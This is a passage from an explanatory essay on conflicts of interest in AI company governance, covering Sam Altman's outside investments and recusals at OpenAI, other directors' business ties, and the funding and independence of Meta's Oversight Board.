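Altman has long said that he owns no shares in OpenAI. In 2023, the company stated on its website that he held no equity directly but had a small indirect interest through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. The larger conflicts come from his other investments. The *Wall Street Journal* estimated in June 2024 that these were worth at least $2.8 billion and reported that several of the companies he had invested in did business with OpenAI or hoped to.

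OpenAI says in its defence that Altman stays out of deals with companies he has invested in. When it agreed to license content from Reddit in May 2024, OpenAI disclosed in the announcement that he was a Reddit shareholder, that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal. Altman also reportedly recused himself from talks about buying electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company he had backed with $375 million. In April 2025 he stepped down as chair of Oklo, another nuclear company, partly so that Oklo could deal with AI companies without a conflict of interest. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, told the *Journal* that Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about his investments.

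These recusals probably satisfy Delaware law, but they have the same weakness as Henrik Hololei's defence of his Qatar flights. The staff who negotiate with Helion work for Altman and know what he owns. It would be safer for OpenAI to have an outside adviser compare the price with competing offers and report only to the independent directors.

The most serious criticism comes from Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he returned. She said in 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. OpenAI replied that he had held it only as a temporary legal arrangement and had no personal financial interest in it. Even if that is right, the board needed to know about his ownership to manage any conflict it might create.

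Other directors have outside businesses. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents built partly on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service resells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals. Adebayo Ogunlesi leads an infrastructure investor that buys data centres. Reid Hoffman had a similar problem because he and his venture capital firm were investing in so many AI companies, and he resolved it by leaving the board in March 2023.

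In 2019, OpenAI said publicly that only a minority of its directors could have a financial stake in its profit-making arm, and that those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule applied to a partnership that no longer exists. In January 2024, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had refused to show the magazine its conflict-of-interest rules, although the company had promised in its tax filings for years that anyone could see them. That March, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy but did not publish the text.

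Outsiders can read the conditions set by the attorneys general and the foundation's yearly tax return, which includes questions about conflict policies and dealings with insiders. Altman's recusals are much harder to verify because OpenAI is a private company and the only evidence is usually its own statement. If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to disclose its larger dealings with any company in which he has a material interest.

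### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has ruled on AI-generated images and altered videos, but has no authority over the release of Meta's AI models. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, to which it contributed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's safety committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
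|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first members | Anthropic's board | OpenAI's board | Meta chose the co-chairs, who then chose others with it |
| Main power | Elects most directors | Can stop a model's release | Can reverse decisions on posts |
| What outsiders can check | The trust agreement, but not trustees' finances | The attorneys general's conditions, but not the committee's decisions | The board's rules and its published decisions |

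Meta says the trust protects the Oversight Board's independence, which is partly true. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, and the trustees may not remove a member because of how they decided a case. The board's code of conduct also requires members to disclose conflicts and step aside. But the trust will eventually run out of money, and Meta decides whether to add more, so every member has an interest in keeping Meta reasonably satisfied. Recusal can't fix a conflict that all members share, because nobody would be left to hear the case. A longer commitment would help, such as an endowment large enough to pay for the board from its investment returns.

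Meta's Oversight Board has reversed the company in most of the cases it has decided and publishes its reasons, which suggests that Meta has not captured it. However, the board chooses its own cases and tends to pick doubtful ones, and restoring a post has almost no effect on Meta. The company did not consult the board before making bigger changes in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised Meta that April for acting hastily, but its policy recommendations do not bind the company.
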